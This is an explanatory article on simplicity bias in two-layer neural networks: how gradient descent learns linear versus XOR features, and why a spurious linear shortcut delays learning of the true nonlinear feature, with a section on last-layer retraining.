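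### The lazy regime

This solution requires neurons to turn towards the first coordinate, but they barely turn in the lazy regime. With long training in that regime, the network approaches the maximum-margin classifier for the equivalent kernel method. Morwani and colleagues analyse this case for a narrower dataset, in which x₁ is exactly γ or −γ and every other coordinate is a three-point slab. They prove that when d is large enough and γ lies between 7 and a small constant times √d, replacing the slab coordinates never changes the predicted label.

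This guarantee is weaker than the one for the rich regime, and it requires a much wider gap in the linear coordinate. The predicted label stays the same, but the output may change, and the hidden neurons do not align with x₁. A network therefore does not need moving weights to ignore the slabs, although the evidence comes from one special dataset.

A network that starts in the lazy regime may later leave it. Chizat and Bach trained a 1,000-neuron ReLU network on two-dimensional data from very large initial weights, with a small initial step size. The network first approached the maximum-margin classifier for the kernel, which has a smooth boundary. Much later it moved to the maximum-margin classifier for networks with both layers trained, which has a boundary made of straight pieces.

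### Tests on image features

Morwani and colleagues tested whether a few directions also determine a network's predictions on more realistic data. They trained networks with one hidden layer on features from ResNet50, an image network already trained on ImageNet, which represents each photograph as a list of 2,048 numbers. One dataset was Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes, from which they also made a two-class version. Another was Waterbirds, which consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds.

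The table shows the percentage of predictions that changed when they replaced part of one image's features with the same part of another's.

| Dataset | Directions kept by P | Changed after replacing everything else | Changed after replacing the kept directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 6.4% | 47.0% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 12.0% | 89.9% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 6.8% | 36.0% |
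| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 5.4% | 45.2% |
| ImageNet | 150 | 13.1% | 99.8% |

The last column is close to what we would expect if the kept directions fully determined the label. For example, two random images from ten equally common classes have different labels 90% of the time. The figure for Waterbirds is lower because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by roughly three to one, so a random replacement often comes from the same class. It also makes sense that more classes need more directions, though 150 is still far fewer than the 999 a linear classifier could use to separate ImageNet's thousand classes.

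However, these networks still responded to the other directions, so their bias was weaker than extreme simplicity bias. Replacing everything outside P changed the outputs by 29% of their size on two-class Imagenette, 25% on Waterbirds and 39% on MNIST-CIFAR, although the predicted label usually stayed the same. The pretrained features also make the task easier, because ResNet50 already largely separates the classes. And a single direction among 2,048 features may combine several properties that a person would recognise, such as colour and shape.

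If the first network leaves useful directions unused, a second network can learn from them. Morwani and colleagues use this idea in OrthoP, an ensemble method they propose. After training one network, they remove the directions it relies on from the inputs, train the next network on what remains, and combine the networks' predictions. Unlike in the ordinary ensembles that Shah and colleagues tested, the members cannot all rely on the same simple feature. Morwani and colleagues report that OrthoP ensembles were significantly more robust to Gaussian noise. Adding noise is a mild change, though, and is not the same as making the simple feature misleading.

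### Linear solutions without infinite width

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, reach a linear solution in a different way. Their network has no constant terms and can have as few as two neurons. It uses Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a constant α between 0 and 1 instead of setting them to zero. The data must be linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that whenever x is in the training set with one label, −x is in it with the other label.

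Under some technical conditions, gradient flow from sufficiently small initial weights provably converges to a multiple of w*·x, where w* is the direction of the linear boundary farthest from the data. This happens with probability at least 1 − 2^−(m−1) for a network with m neurons, or 99.8% for ten neurons. On symmetric data, every network with the largest possible margin is linear, so the simplest solution is also the maximum-margin solution.

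The proof follows the neurons throughout training. Suppose class +1 has examples at (2, 0) and (0, 1), and class −1 has examples at (−2, 0) and (0, −1). While the weights are tiny, each neuron turns either towards the average of y x over the examples, which points along (2, 1), or directly away from it. The network then behaves like one with two neurons. At this stage, its output for (2, 0) is four times its output for (0, 1), so (0, 1) soon has a larger influence on the gradient. The neurons gradually turn towards (1, 2), the direction in which both examples have the same output.

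The final rule in this example combines the two coordinates, and neither coordinate could classify all the examples alone. "One linear feature" therefore means one direction in the input space, which may combine several coordinates. In the theorem of Morwani and colleagues, that direction is a single coordinate because their assumptions make the classes linearly separable along only one coordinate.

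Lyu and colleagues find that without symmetry, the straight boundary that gradient flow converges to need not have the largest margin. They take any linearly separable dataset and add only three examples, all labelled +1, with one far out along w* and the other two close to the boundary, far apart on either side. A network with a bent boundary could then achieve a larger margin than any with a straight one. But if the initial weights are small enough, gradient flow still converges to a straight boundary with probability at least 1 − 2^−m. The example far out along w* dominates the early gradient, and the neurons line up with it before the other examples have much influence.

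This does not contradict Chizat and Bach, who take the number of neurons to infinity while keeping the initial weights at a fixed scale. Lyu and colleagues fix the number of neurons and make the initial weights as small as necessary. The comparison suggests that a large margin cannot fully explain why networks learn linear rules. Early alignment can produce a linear rule even when a nonlinear one would have the larger margin.

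A network trained on separable data does not always rely on a single direction. *Neural collapse* means that the last hidden layer's outputs become nearly identical within each class. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) studies ReLU networks on orthogonally separable data, where examples of the same class point in broadly similar directions and examples of opposite classes point away from each other. Starting from small weights, the neurons split into two groups, and each group approaches the maximum-margin direction for its own class. If those two directions are not exactly opposite, the network depends on two dimensions of the input, and its decision boundary can bend at the origin.

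### What this means for Gaussian clusters

None of these theorems strictly covers a Gaussian mixture. Because the clusters overlap, no network has a positive margin on the full distribution, so training has no maximum-margin solution to approach. Chizat and Bach's theorem for ordinary ReLU also assumes that the inputs are bounded. Cutting off the tails would solve this problem, but the gap γ would then depend on where we cut, and so on the rarest examples.

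A linearly separable finite sample has a maximum-margin network, but the two-neuron formula may not describe it. The argument for the formula relies on every combination of coordinate values being possible. With 49 slab coordinates, there are more than 500 trillion patterns of +1s and −1s, and a training set contains only a tiny fraction of them. The absence of the rest may allow a solution that uses the other coordinates or even the noise.

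*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) lists more than ten papers that prove two-layer networks learn a linear boundary on linearly separable data. Tsoy and Konstantinov note that earlier proofs of simplicity bias required the training data to be either linearly separable or one-dimensional. For overlapping clusters, Vasudeva and colleagues need a different proof, which analyzes the gradient rather than the margin. When no line comes close to separating the clusters, a linear rule doesn't fit the data, so the network has to learn a nonlinear one.

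## How do two-layer networks learn clusters that no line can separate?

The standard example of such data is the XOR mixture, which has four clusters arranged so that opposite clusters share a label. Class +1 could have clusters centred at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and class −1 at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The name comes from the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Rotating the clusters by 45 degrees puts one in each quadrant, and the label then depends on whether the two coordinates have the same sign.

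Networks usually learn the difference between the class means first, but here both classes have their mean at the origin, so that difference is zero. A line through the origin classifies exactly half of the examples correctly. A line elsewhere can separate one cluster from the other three, but it still misclassifies one of the four clusters.

### Four neuron directions

Four neurons are enough to solve the problem. Two of them point along (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and have outer weight 1, and the other two point along (0, 1) and (0, −1) and have outer weight −1. Together they compute

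f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) = |x₁| − |x₂|.

This is positive when the nearest centre belongs to class +1 and negative when it belongs to class −1. If the clusters are equally common and have the same round shape, that rule is Bayes-optimal.

Without constant terms, a network needs at least four neurons to classify these clusters correctly. For the output to be positive at (1, 0), at least one neuron with a positive outer weight must be active there. That neuron is off at (−1, 0), where its input has the opposite sign, so class +1 needs a second neuron. Class −1 needs two more for the same reason.

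A simplified example shows how gradient descent can find these directions. Suppose each cluster is a single point at its centre, and a neuron with outer weight 1 starts at (0.006, 0.008) while the network's output is still close to zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) activate it. The label of the first point has the same sign as the outer weight, so gradient descent moves the neuron towards that point. The second label has the opposite sign, so the neuron also moves away from the second point. With the logistic loss and η = 0.1, the neuron moves to (0.0185, −0.0045). Now (0, −1) activates it instead of (0, 1), and the next step takes it to (0.031, 0.008). The second coordinate keeps changing sign while the first keeps growing, so the neuron turns towards (1, 0).

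A neuron that starts with a negative first coordinate turns towards (−1, 0) instead. Neurons with negative outer weights turn towards (0, 1) or (0, −1), depending on the sign of their second coordinate.

### How much data a network needs

Refinetti and colleagues, in their 2021 paper on Gaussian mixtures, study this problem when the input has a very large number of coordinates, D. The four centres lie in a plane, and the other D − 2 coordinates contain only noise. The lowest possible error is

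½ [1 − erf(|μ| / (2σ√D))²],

where |μ|/√D is the distance of each centre from the origin and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. The error function, erf, rises from 0 towards 1 as the clusters move apart relative to the noise. It appears squared because there are two boundaries, which cross at the origin. Noise causes a mistake only if it carries a point across one of them, since crossing both takes the point to the opposite cluster, which has the same label.

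If the centres are at distance 1 and σ = 1, erf(0.5) is 0.52 and the lowest possible error is about 0.36, so a network that misclassifies 36% of examples may have learned the task as well as possible. Halving the noise to σ = 0.5 gives erf(1) = 0.84 and a minimum error of about 0.14.

Refinetti and colleagues predict a network's behaviour by tracking two sets of numbers. The first, M, contains each neuron's average input on each cluster before the ReLU, which is proportional to the dot product of the neuron's weights and the cluster's centre. The second, Q, contains the covariances of the neurons' inputs within a cluster. For example, a neuron whose weight vector has length one and points along (1, 0) has average inputs of 1 and −1 on the two clusters of class +1 and 0 on the other two, with variance σ². If the weight vector instead points along a noise coordinate, the variance is the same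 but the average input is 0 on all four clusters.

Within a cluster, the neurons' inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution that M and Q determine completely, so a closed set of equations for M, Q and the outer weights is enough to predict the error. In the equation for M, one term pulls a neuron towards the centres of the class that its outer weight favours and pushes it away from the other centres. The strength of each pull or push depends on how often inputs from that cluster activate the neuron. Other terms correct for the network's current output. With four neurons there are 26 equations, but the symmetry of the clusters reduces the search for an end point to four unknowns.

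The equations assume that training minimises the squared error and uses each example only once. They agree well with a simulated run of an eight-neuron network at D = 1,000. In that run, the neurons moved towards the four centres, and the classification error approached the lowest possible value. The neurons later drifted slightly away, because pointing exactly at the centres does not minimise the squared error.

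According to this analysis, a four-neuron network can come close to the optimal error at every noise level with a number of examples proportional to D. Kernel methods need about D² examples just to beat random guessing, and so do networks in the lazy regime, whose hidden neurons keep nearly random directions.

Random neurons do badly here because they hardly distinguish the clusters. Moving from one centre to another changes a random neuron's input by only about 1/√D, while the noise spreads that input by about σ. The neuron's average output is almost linear over such a small change, so the four clusters keep their XOR arrangement in the random neurons' outputs, and a new last layer can't separate them. The D² also arises because a kernel method treats all directions alike. It has to find one useful product of two coordinates among roughly D²/2, whereas a network in the rich regime only has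 to turn its neurons towards the right plane.

A sample size proportional to D can still be large. In the simulated run, the neurons were closest to the centres after about 300 examples per input coordinate, or 300,000 in total, while D² is a million. The network's advantage becomes much larger as D grows.

The comparison also depends on how far apart the clusters are. If their distance from the origin grows in proportion to √D while σ stays fixed, random features eventually classify them perfectly too. When Refinetti and colleagues placed the centres far apart in one direction and close together in another, random features did better than chance but worse than the trained network.

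### Why four neurons usually fail

A four-neuron network can represent the solution, but training may not find it. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, calculate how often training succeeds. They train both layers with the logistic loss and a small penalty on large weights, starting from random Gaussian weights and using one new example per step. In the limit of high dimension and then very low noise, the network reaches the correct solution with probability 3/32, or about 9%. Otherwise, it settles on a classifier with substantial error. The success rate in simulations with D = 500 matched the prediction.

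The fraction 3/32 is the probability that four neurons each turn towards a different cluster centre. In the low-noise limit, the sign of a neuron's outer weight never changes, and it determines which class the neuron favours. The neuron's initial weights then determine which of that class's two centres it turns towards. Each neuron is therefore equally likely to end up in any of the four directions, independently of the others. Of the 4⁴ = 256 possible outcomes, 4! = 24 put one neuron in each direction, and 24/256 = 3/32.

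Ben Arous and colleagues calculate the same probability in two steps. The chance that exactly two of the four outer weights are positive is 3/8. Each pair of neurons then has a 1/2 chance of splitting between its two centres, which gives 3/8 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/32.

Of the 232 ways to fail, 144 leave exactly one direction empty. If the empty direction is (0, −1), for example, the network computes a multiple of |x₁| − ReLU(x₂). This is positive near (0, −1), so the network misclassifies that entire cluster and has an error of about 25%.

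A network in this situation has not reached a true minimum of the loss. Ben Arous and colleagues count 39 separate sets of points where a four-neuron network can come to rest, of which only the 24 correct solutions are stable. In principle, SGD could leave the others. But in a related problem with two clusters and two neurons, they found that the network could not escape without noise, and that even with noise, escape took far longer than the initial training.

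That two-cluster problem also helps explain the failures. Even when the noise is low enough for a line to separate the clusters, a two-neuron network fails half the time because both outer weights may have the same sign. The difficulty comes from having no spare neurons, not from the task being nonlinear.

Wider networks are more likely to have at least one neuron in each of the four directions. If each neuron lands independently and is equally likely to land in any direction, the chance of covering all four is about 38% with six neurons, 78% with ten, and 99% with twenty. Ben Arous and colleagues connect this to the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, the idea that large networks succeed because they are more likely to contain a small group of neurons whose initial weights happen to suit the task.

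The 9% success rate is compatible with the near-optimal four-neuron networks of Refinetti and colleagues, because their error curve describes the end point of a successful run, not the average over all runs, and they report that some runs fail. In sets of 20 simulations, wider networks were more likely to reach the optimal solution, but the successful ones were no more accurate than successful four-neuron networks. For this reason, they used ten neurons in some comparisons. The 3/32 figure may not apply exactly to their simulations, which had more noise and used the squared error.

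### Finding the directions from a random start

When the input dimension D is large, a randomly initialised neuron points almost entirely along the noise coordinates. Its overlap with the plane of the centres is about 1/√D of its length. Refinetti and colleagues start their equations from larger overlaps, so they leave out the earliest part of training.

Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proves a result that covers learning clusters no line can separate. Each of the d input coordinates is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is −x₁x₂. This is an XOR problem with clusters at the corners of a square, where the noise in the other coordinates is ±1 rather than Gaussian.

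Glasgow trains both layers of a ReLU network simultaneously, using ordinary SGD with the logistic loss. With suitable settings and a width that may grow as a power of d, the average loss on new data approaches zero as d grows. Training uses d times a power of log d examples, whereas the kernel method corresponding to lazy training needs about d². This is nearly the fewest possible for any method that treats all directions alike. Earlier proofs with similar sample counts relied on unusual networks, modified training or advance knowledge of which coordinate axes the data used.

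The proof divides training into two phases. In the first, the network's output is so small that the neurons hardly affect one another. To see what one neuron learns, we can pair each input with another that has the same noise but comes from the opposite cluster, which has the same label. If both inputs activate the neuron, their effects on it within the plane of the cluster centres cancel. The pair has an effect there only if the clusters' positions, rather than the noise, determine which of the two inputs activates the neuron.

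This rarely happens at first, since the neuron points almost entirely along the noise. It becomes more common as the neuron turns towards the plane, so the useful part of its weights grows exponentially. That part starts at 1/√d of the neuron's length and takes time proportional to log d to become a large share of it. Raising the dimension d from 10,000 to a million therefore makes this phase only about 50% longer.

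The small initial push also suggests why the network needs about d examples. The push is on the order of 1/√d. An average over m examples has a random error of about 1/√m in any given direction, so m must be at least comparable to d for the push to be distinguishable from this error. Glasgow's theorem uses batches slightly larger than d.

By the end of the first phase, each of the four cluster centres has at least a tenth of all neurons pointing strongly towards it. In the second phase, the neurons interact. The cluster that the network classifies worst produces the largest gradients, so the neurons that point towards it grow fastest, and the network gradually comes to classify all four clusters about equally well. Training both layers together helps because a neuron that has found a useful direction gains a larger outer weight, which speeds up the growth of its incoming weights. The remaining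 neurons fall behind, and the network can succeed even if many of them never find a useful direction.

### More clusters, and neurons with thresholds

Shi, Wei and Liang (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning*, extend the idea to mixtures with many clusters. In their network, each neuron also has a fixed threshold b and is active only when w·x > b. They consider the average push on a neuron at the start of training,

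G(w, b) = average of y x over the examples with w·x > b, counting the other examples as zero.

A direction is a *gradient feature* if a randomly initialised neuron has a reasonable chance of receiving a large gradient that points almost exactly along it or opposite to it. Shi and colleagues prove that training finds a network whose error is close to that of the best small network built from gradient features. To apply this result to a particular kind of data, they need to work out which directions are gradient features and how well a network built from them can perform.

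For Gaussian mixtures, the gradient features include the directions of all the cluster centres, because a high enough threshold leaves some neurons active on almost every example from one cluster and almost none from the others. For the XOR mixture, the push on such a neuron is a quarter of the cluster's centre, multiplied by the cluster's label. Contributions from different clusters don't cancel, so a single step of gradient descent can point neurons at all four centres.

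The theorem covers up to 2d clusters with any assignment of labels, including XOR. The centres must be nearly at right angles or point away from each other, and the network needs many more neurons than there are clusters. Under these conditions, gradient descent reaches a small error.

Shi and colleagues report that their method needs only about (log d)² examples for four XOR clusters, far fewer than Refinetti and colleagues' figure of d. The two figures are not directly comparable because, in the main case of Shi and colleagues' theorem, the clusters barely overlap: their centres are about √d from the origin, while the noise in each coordinate stays fixed. Refinetti and colleagues found that random features also work at such distances. The theorem allows closer clusters, but the number of neurons it requires then grows very quickly.

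One gradient step is not always enough. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks After One Gradient Step*, study Gaussian mixtures whose clusters share a mean and differ only in shape, with the number of examples, the dimension and the width all growing in proportion. They find that a single step teaches the network only one direction related to the labels, while XOR requires at least two directions.

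### When there is no gap between the classes

The second phase of Glasgow's proof depends on the Boolean clusters never coming close to the boundary. With Gaussian inputs, the network might learn some clusters much better than others, and neurons could then start to grow in the wrong direction. Glasgow knew of no direct way to extend that phase to Gaussian data.

In *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, Braun and Imaizumi (2026) solve a version of this problem. Their data form a single Gaussian cloud around the origin rather than four clusters, and the label is −1 if x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and +1 otherwise. There is no gap between the classes, and about 15% of examples lie within 0.1 of the boundary.

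Individual neurons grow at different rates on this data, which makes them hard to follow one by one. Braun and Imaizumi therefore sort them into four blocks by the sign of each neuron's outer weight and the direction it initially leans towards. They prove that the blocks stay nearly equal in total strength during the first phase, even though the strengths of individual neurons within a block do not stay close. For the second phase, they assume the blocks are exactly equal in strength to work out how the network's output grows.

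They conclude that ordinary SGD on both layers learns the task from a sample of size d times a power of log d, as in the Boolean case. Once d is large enough, the network is very likely to correctly label any point at a fixed distance from the boundary. The guarantee for the loss is much weaker because points near the boundary dominate the loss. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log log d), so going from a million dimensions to a trillion lowers it by only about 11%. In simulations, the trained network misclassified only points extremely close to the boundary.

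None of these proofs exactly covers the XOR mixture with heavily overlapping clusters. In Braun and Imaizumi's data, a point's position always determines its label, whereas in the mixture with σ = 1, more than a third of the points lie on the wrong side of the boundary. The best evidence for that case is still Refinetti and colleagues' equations, which agree with simulations.

### A slower start than a linear feature

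Gradient descent can therefore learn nonlinear features when no linear feature is available, with far less data than a kernel method needs. The proofs also make it clearer what changes when a linear feature is available.

When one coordinate equals the label, as in the slab theorem of Shah and colleagues, every example that activates a neuron pushes the neuron's weight on that coordinate in the same direction. About half of the examples activate a given neuron, so the average push is about 0.5 from the first step. Glasgow's formula gives a corresponding push of about 0.4/√d towards an XOR direction. At d = 10,000 that is 0.004, roughly 125 times smaller.

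The network learns the slab coordinate slowly at first for the same reason, and it learns the linear coordinate sooner. The XOR mixture has no competing linear coordinate, so the small gradient signal has time to build up. Adding a linear shortcut to the XOR clusters would create the same competition.

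## What happens when a misleading linear feature competes with a nonlinear true one?

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) adds a linear shortcut to the XOR problem and analyses SGD on the resulting data. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, the XOR of the first two coordinates. The third coordinate, x₃, equals the label on most examples and has the opposite sign on the remaining fraction λ. The other coordinates are random noise.

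XOR is the core feature, the one that determines the label. The shortcut x₃ is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in training but may not elsewhere. Examples where x₃ agrees with the label form the majority group, and the rest form the minority group. A network that uses only x₃ gets every majority example right and every minority example wrong.

The first three coordinates place the data in eight clusters, one at each corner of a cube. With λ = 0.1, each of the four majority clusters holds 22.5% of the data, and each of the four minority clusters holds 2.5%. The proof depends on the clusters being Boolean rather than Gaussian, because ±1 inputs allow LaBonte and Muthukumar to write the average gradients exactly.

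The set-up resembles Shah and colleagues' noisy linear block, but here the network can't rely on memorising the exceptions, since SGD draws new examples at every step.

### How the shortcut gets ahead

The network has no bias terms, and SGD trains both layers. Each neuron starts with an incoming weight vector of small length θ in a random direction and an outer weight of θ or −θ. The two most important parts of the incoming weights are the shortcut weight, which is the weight on x₃, and the core weight, which measures how far the neuron points towards the XOR clusters of the class that its outer weight favours.

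While the network's output is close to zero, the average push on a neuron's shortcut weight is (½ − λ)a, where a is its outer weight. The shortcut weight is therefore always pushed towards the same sign as a. If random initialization gives the two weights opposite signs, the shortcut weight has to pass through zero before the signs match.

One of LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations uses d = 100, λ = 0.1, θ = 0.01 and a learning rate of η = 0.05. A typical shortcut weight in it starts at about 0.001 in size and moves by 0.0002 per step, so a misaligned one changes sign after about five steps.

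Once the signs match, the outer weight and the shortcut weight speed up each other's growth. In the same example, both soon grow by about 2% per step, doubling roughly every 35 steps.

The core weight also grows exponentially during this period, and nothing slows it yet. But the shortcut starts far ahead, because the initial push towards XOR is smaller by a factor of about √d, ignoring powers of log d. After a number of steps proportional to (log log d)/η, the network's predictions match x₃ on almost every input, although its outputs are still tiny.

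### How the shortcut suppresses the core feature

For the rest of training, the shortcut slows the learning of XOR. The network's output is now roughly γx₃, where γ > 0, so the margin y f(x) is about γ for majority examples and −γ for minority examples.

An example with margin γ has an influence of 1/(1 + e^γ) on the gradient. This influence falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.1 at a margin of 2.2 and 0.01 at 4.6. The network could learn XOR from majority examples as well as from any others, but they lose most of their influence once the network uses the shortcut to classify them confidently.

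The growing shortcut weight also changes which inputs activate each neuron. Once this weight is large compared with the noise weights, x₃ alone almost always determines whether the neuron is active, as the linear coordinate did in Shah and colleagues' theorem. An example's position among the XOR clusters then rarely affects activation, so the neuron learns little from that position.

Minority examples keep influencing training because the network misclassifies them with high confidence. They reduce the shortcut weight and increase the core weight. Whether they can reverse the network's reliance on the shortcut depends on how many there are.

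### The theorem

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that minority examples can't reverse the outcome in time if λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as the dimension d grows. With suitably small initial weights and large enough batches, the network's accuracy then tends to 100% on the majority group and to zero on the minority group, where random guessing would get 50%.

The condition on λ comes from the last part of training. By the end of the period the theorem covers, γ has grown to about log log d, so each majority example has an influence of about 1/log d. The shortcut weight keeps growing only if the majority's remaining influence exceeds the minority's, which is about λ. The rest of the proof also works for constant λ.

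The condition still allows many counterexamples to the shortcut in each SGD batch. If λ = 1/(log d)², for instance, it is about 0.012 at d = 10,000, and a batch of 10,000 examples would contain about 118 from the minority group. The theorem requires even larger batches.

The theorem holds at roughly the sample size that Glasgow proved sufficient for XOR without a shortcut, provided θ shrinks no faster than a power of 1/log d. Smaller initial weights require larger batches.

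The theorem covers only a limited period of training, so it does not rule out the network learning XOR later. Overall accuracy can also approach 100% under the theorem, since the minority group becomes a vanishing share of the data, so a test set drawn from the same distribution would barely reveal the problem.

*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) had already proved a similar result for the start of training. If the spurious feature is much less noisy than the core one, a two-layer network's early output depends almost entirely on the spurious feature, even when the core feature predicts the label better. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that this proof uses the squared error and approximates the network by a linear model, similar to the one used for lazy training. Their own proof follows the nonlinear network throughout.

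### When the shortcut fails on a fixed share of examples

If λ stays constant as d grows, the minority examples eventually stop the shortcut weight from growing. The two groups' pushes on it balance when

γ = γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ).

At λ = 0.1, γ* is 2.2. Under the logistic loss, an output of this size corresponds to 90% confidence in the predicted label, which is exactly how often x₃ is right.

LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations show that the network can then learn XOR. They trained a network with ten neurons on 100-dimensional inputs, using 5,000 new examples per step. For large enough λ, several neurons began to learn the core feature around step 500, after 2.5 million examples. The shortcut weights grew exponentially at first and then shrank. In simulations with 50 neurons and a larger λ, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly.

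The neurons also split into two groups, one with large core weights and small shortcut weights, and the other with the reverse. This is rich feature learning, even though the shortcut is misleading. A larger λ put more neurons in the core group, but the shortcut never disappeared completely.

### How long the core feature takes to overtake the shortcut

To estimate when the core feature overtakes the shortcut, LaBonte and Muthukumar simplify the problem to one representative neuron. Its outer weight always has the same size as its shortcut weight, and it starts at the balance point, where the shortcut weight is √γ*.

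At λ = 0.1, majority examples make up 90% of the data and have an influence of 0.1 each, while minority examples make up 10% and have an influence of 0.9 each. Each group therefore has a total influence of 0.09. Their opposite effects on the shortcut weight cancel, but both groups increase the core weight, with a combined influence of 0.18.

The core weight therefore grows exponentially at the rate

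R = 2λ(1 − λ)γ*.

The extra factor γ* is the square of the outer weight. If the core weight starts at c₀, it catches up with the shortcut weight after a time of

τ* = log(√γ* / c₀) / R.

With c₀ = 0.01, the formula gives the following results.

| λ | γ* | Growth rate R | Crossing time τ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.396 | 12.6 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.091 | 59.0 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.014 | 404 |

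One unit of time is 1/η steps, so at η = 0.05 the crossing takes about 250 steps for λ = 0.1 and 1,180 for λ = 0.01. Reaching the balance point from a shortcut weight of 0.01 would take roughly another 11 to 13 units for either λ. Starting with a core weight ten times smaller adds 5.8 units at λ = 0.1 and 25 at λ = 0.01.

Making the minority group ten times rarer delays the core feature much more than making that feature's initial weight ten times smaller. The delay also fits the theorem. As λ approaches zero, the crossing time grows without limit, so a training run of fixed length ends before the core feature catches up.

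This part of the analysis is not a full proof. The formula ignores the effect of the growing core weight on the margins, though LaBonte and Muthukumar argue that this effect changes the crossing time only by an amount independent of c₀. More significantly, the analysis replaces the network with one neuron and treats an upper bound on the core weight's growth as its actual growth. They leave the analysis of the whole network open.

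The simplified neuron also differs from the simulated networks. It holds both features, whereas the simulated networks put them in different neurons. And at λ = 0.4, where the shortcut is weak, the formula gives a crossing time of 21, longer than at λ = 0.1. The outer weight is tied to the shortcut weight, so a weak shortcut keeps the outer weight small and slows all of the neuron's learning. The formula is therefore more useful for strong shortcuts than for weak ones.

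### Experiments with harder features

LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations agree with earlier experiments in *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024), which cover a wider range of features. The Boolean features dataset in those experiments also uses inputs of ±1. The core feature is a function of some of the coordinates and sets the label. The spurious feature is a function of different coordinates and agrees with the label on a chosen share of the examples.

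The features were parities, of which XOR is the two-coordinate case, and staircase functions, which depend on the sign of a sum like x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. A typical experiment paired a spurious parity of 4 coordinates with a core parity of 10, or a spurious 7-term staircase with a core 14-term one.

Qiu and colleagues trained two-layer networks of 100 neurons using SGD, mostly with new examples at each step. The networks learned the core feature more slowly when the spurious feature was simpler or more strongly correlated with it. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core one caused a substantial delay. Training time changed little until the two features agreed on about 80% of examples, then rose steeply. But the networks still learned the core feature perfectly when the features agreed on 99% of examples.

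That last result is compatible with LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem because Qiu and colleagues kept the agreement fixed and trained until the core feature emerged, while in the theorem the minority group can shrink and training time is limited. With a fixed dataset, the delay can become permanent. In many of Qiu and colleagues' parity runs on limited data, the networks never learned the core feature well, and the outcome depended heavily on the random initial weights.

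Their calculations help explain the steep rise. Suppose part of the network has learned to use the spurious feature as well as possible, and the rest still outputs values close to zero. The gradient for the core feature is then 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be without the correlation, where λ is again the share of examples on which the features disagree. The factor is 0.96 at 60% agreement, 0.64 at 80%, 0.36 at 90% and 0.04 at 99%. This factor is twice the combined influence of the two groups in the crossing-time calculation, because that influence is 0.5 without the correlation.

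Qiu and colleagues also found that different neurons learned the core and spurious features. The core neurons were those whose weights on the spurious feature had not risen sharply at the start of training. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper shows that a neuron that has learned the spurious feature stops receiving any gradient towards the core feature. A very small network may therefore have too few neurons left to learn the core feature. Vasudeva and colleagues later found that networks trained with Adam rely less on the spurious feature in this dataset than those trained with SGD.

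How long the spurious feature lasts depends on how well it predicts the label. When it agreed with the core feature on about 60% of examples, it faded from the hidden layer as the network learned the core feature, but it stayed when agreement was high, even with regularisation.

There is less evidence for separate groups of neurons in image networks. Qiu and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet50 on Waterbirds, once to predict the bird and once to predict the background. The bird classifier gave significant weight to 135 neurons and the background classifier to 72, with six in common. But two random sets of these sizes, drawn from the network's 2,048 final features, would share about five, so the overlap is small mainly because each classifier used few neurons.

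*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that neurons responding mainly to a spurious feature are less stable during training than those responding mainly to the true class. The experiment used Colored MNIST, where the spurious feature is the colour of a handwritten digit. In an 18-layer network, nearly all neurons that responded mainly to the true class after about ten steps continued to do so, while those that responded mainly to colour often changed. In a fully connected network with a high learning rate, single large updates sharply reduced a neuron's use of colour, probably because the network had misclassified minority examples. Whether a network keeps using a spurious feature may therefore depend on the learning rate as well as the data.

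### Retraining the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting retrains the last layer on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from each group, so that the network relies less on its spurious neurons.

Qiu and colleagues measured how this retraining changes the outer weights. In the parity task, the average outer weight of core neurons was 1.6 times that of spurious neurons before retraining and 57 times afterwards. In the staircase task, the ratio rose from 1.8 to 17. Retraining on data with the original correlation raised the ratios to only 3.6 and 2.1, respectively.

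Balancing the data changes the outcome because the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. In the formula for the balance point, λ = ½ gives γ* = 0, so relying on the spurious feature does not lower the logistic loss.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested how data balance affects last-layer retraining on two image and two text datasets. Retraining clearly improved worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the network does worst, only when the held-out data was better balanced than the original training data. On Waterbirds and on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, worst-group accuracy after retraining correlated strongly (r > 0.9) with that of networks trained from the start on data with the same balance.

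This does not quite match Qiu and colleagues' finding that retraining helps somewhat even on the original training data. One difference is that Qiu and colleagues used heavy regularisation for that result, which can remove small weights from the last layer, while Hill and colleagues used none. Both groups find that balanced data helps far more.

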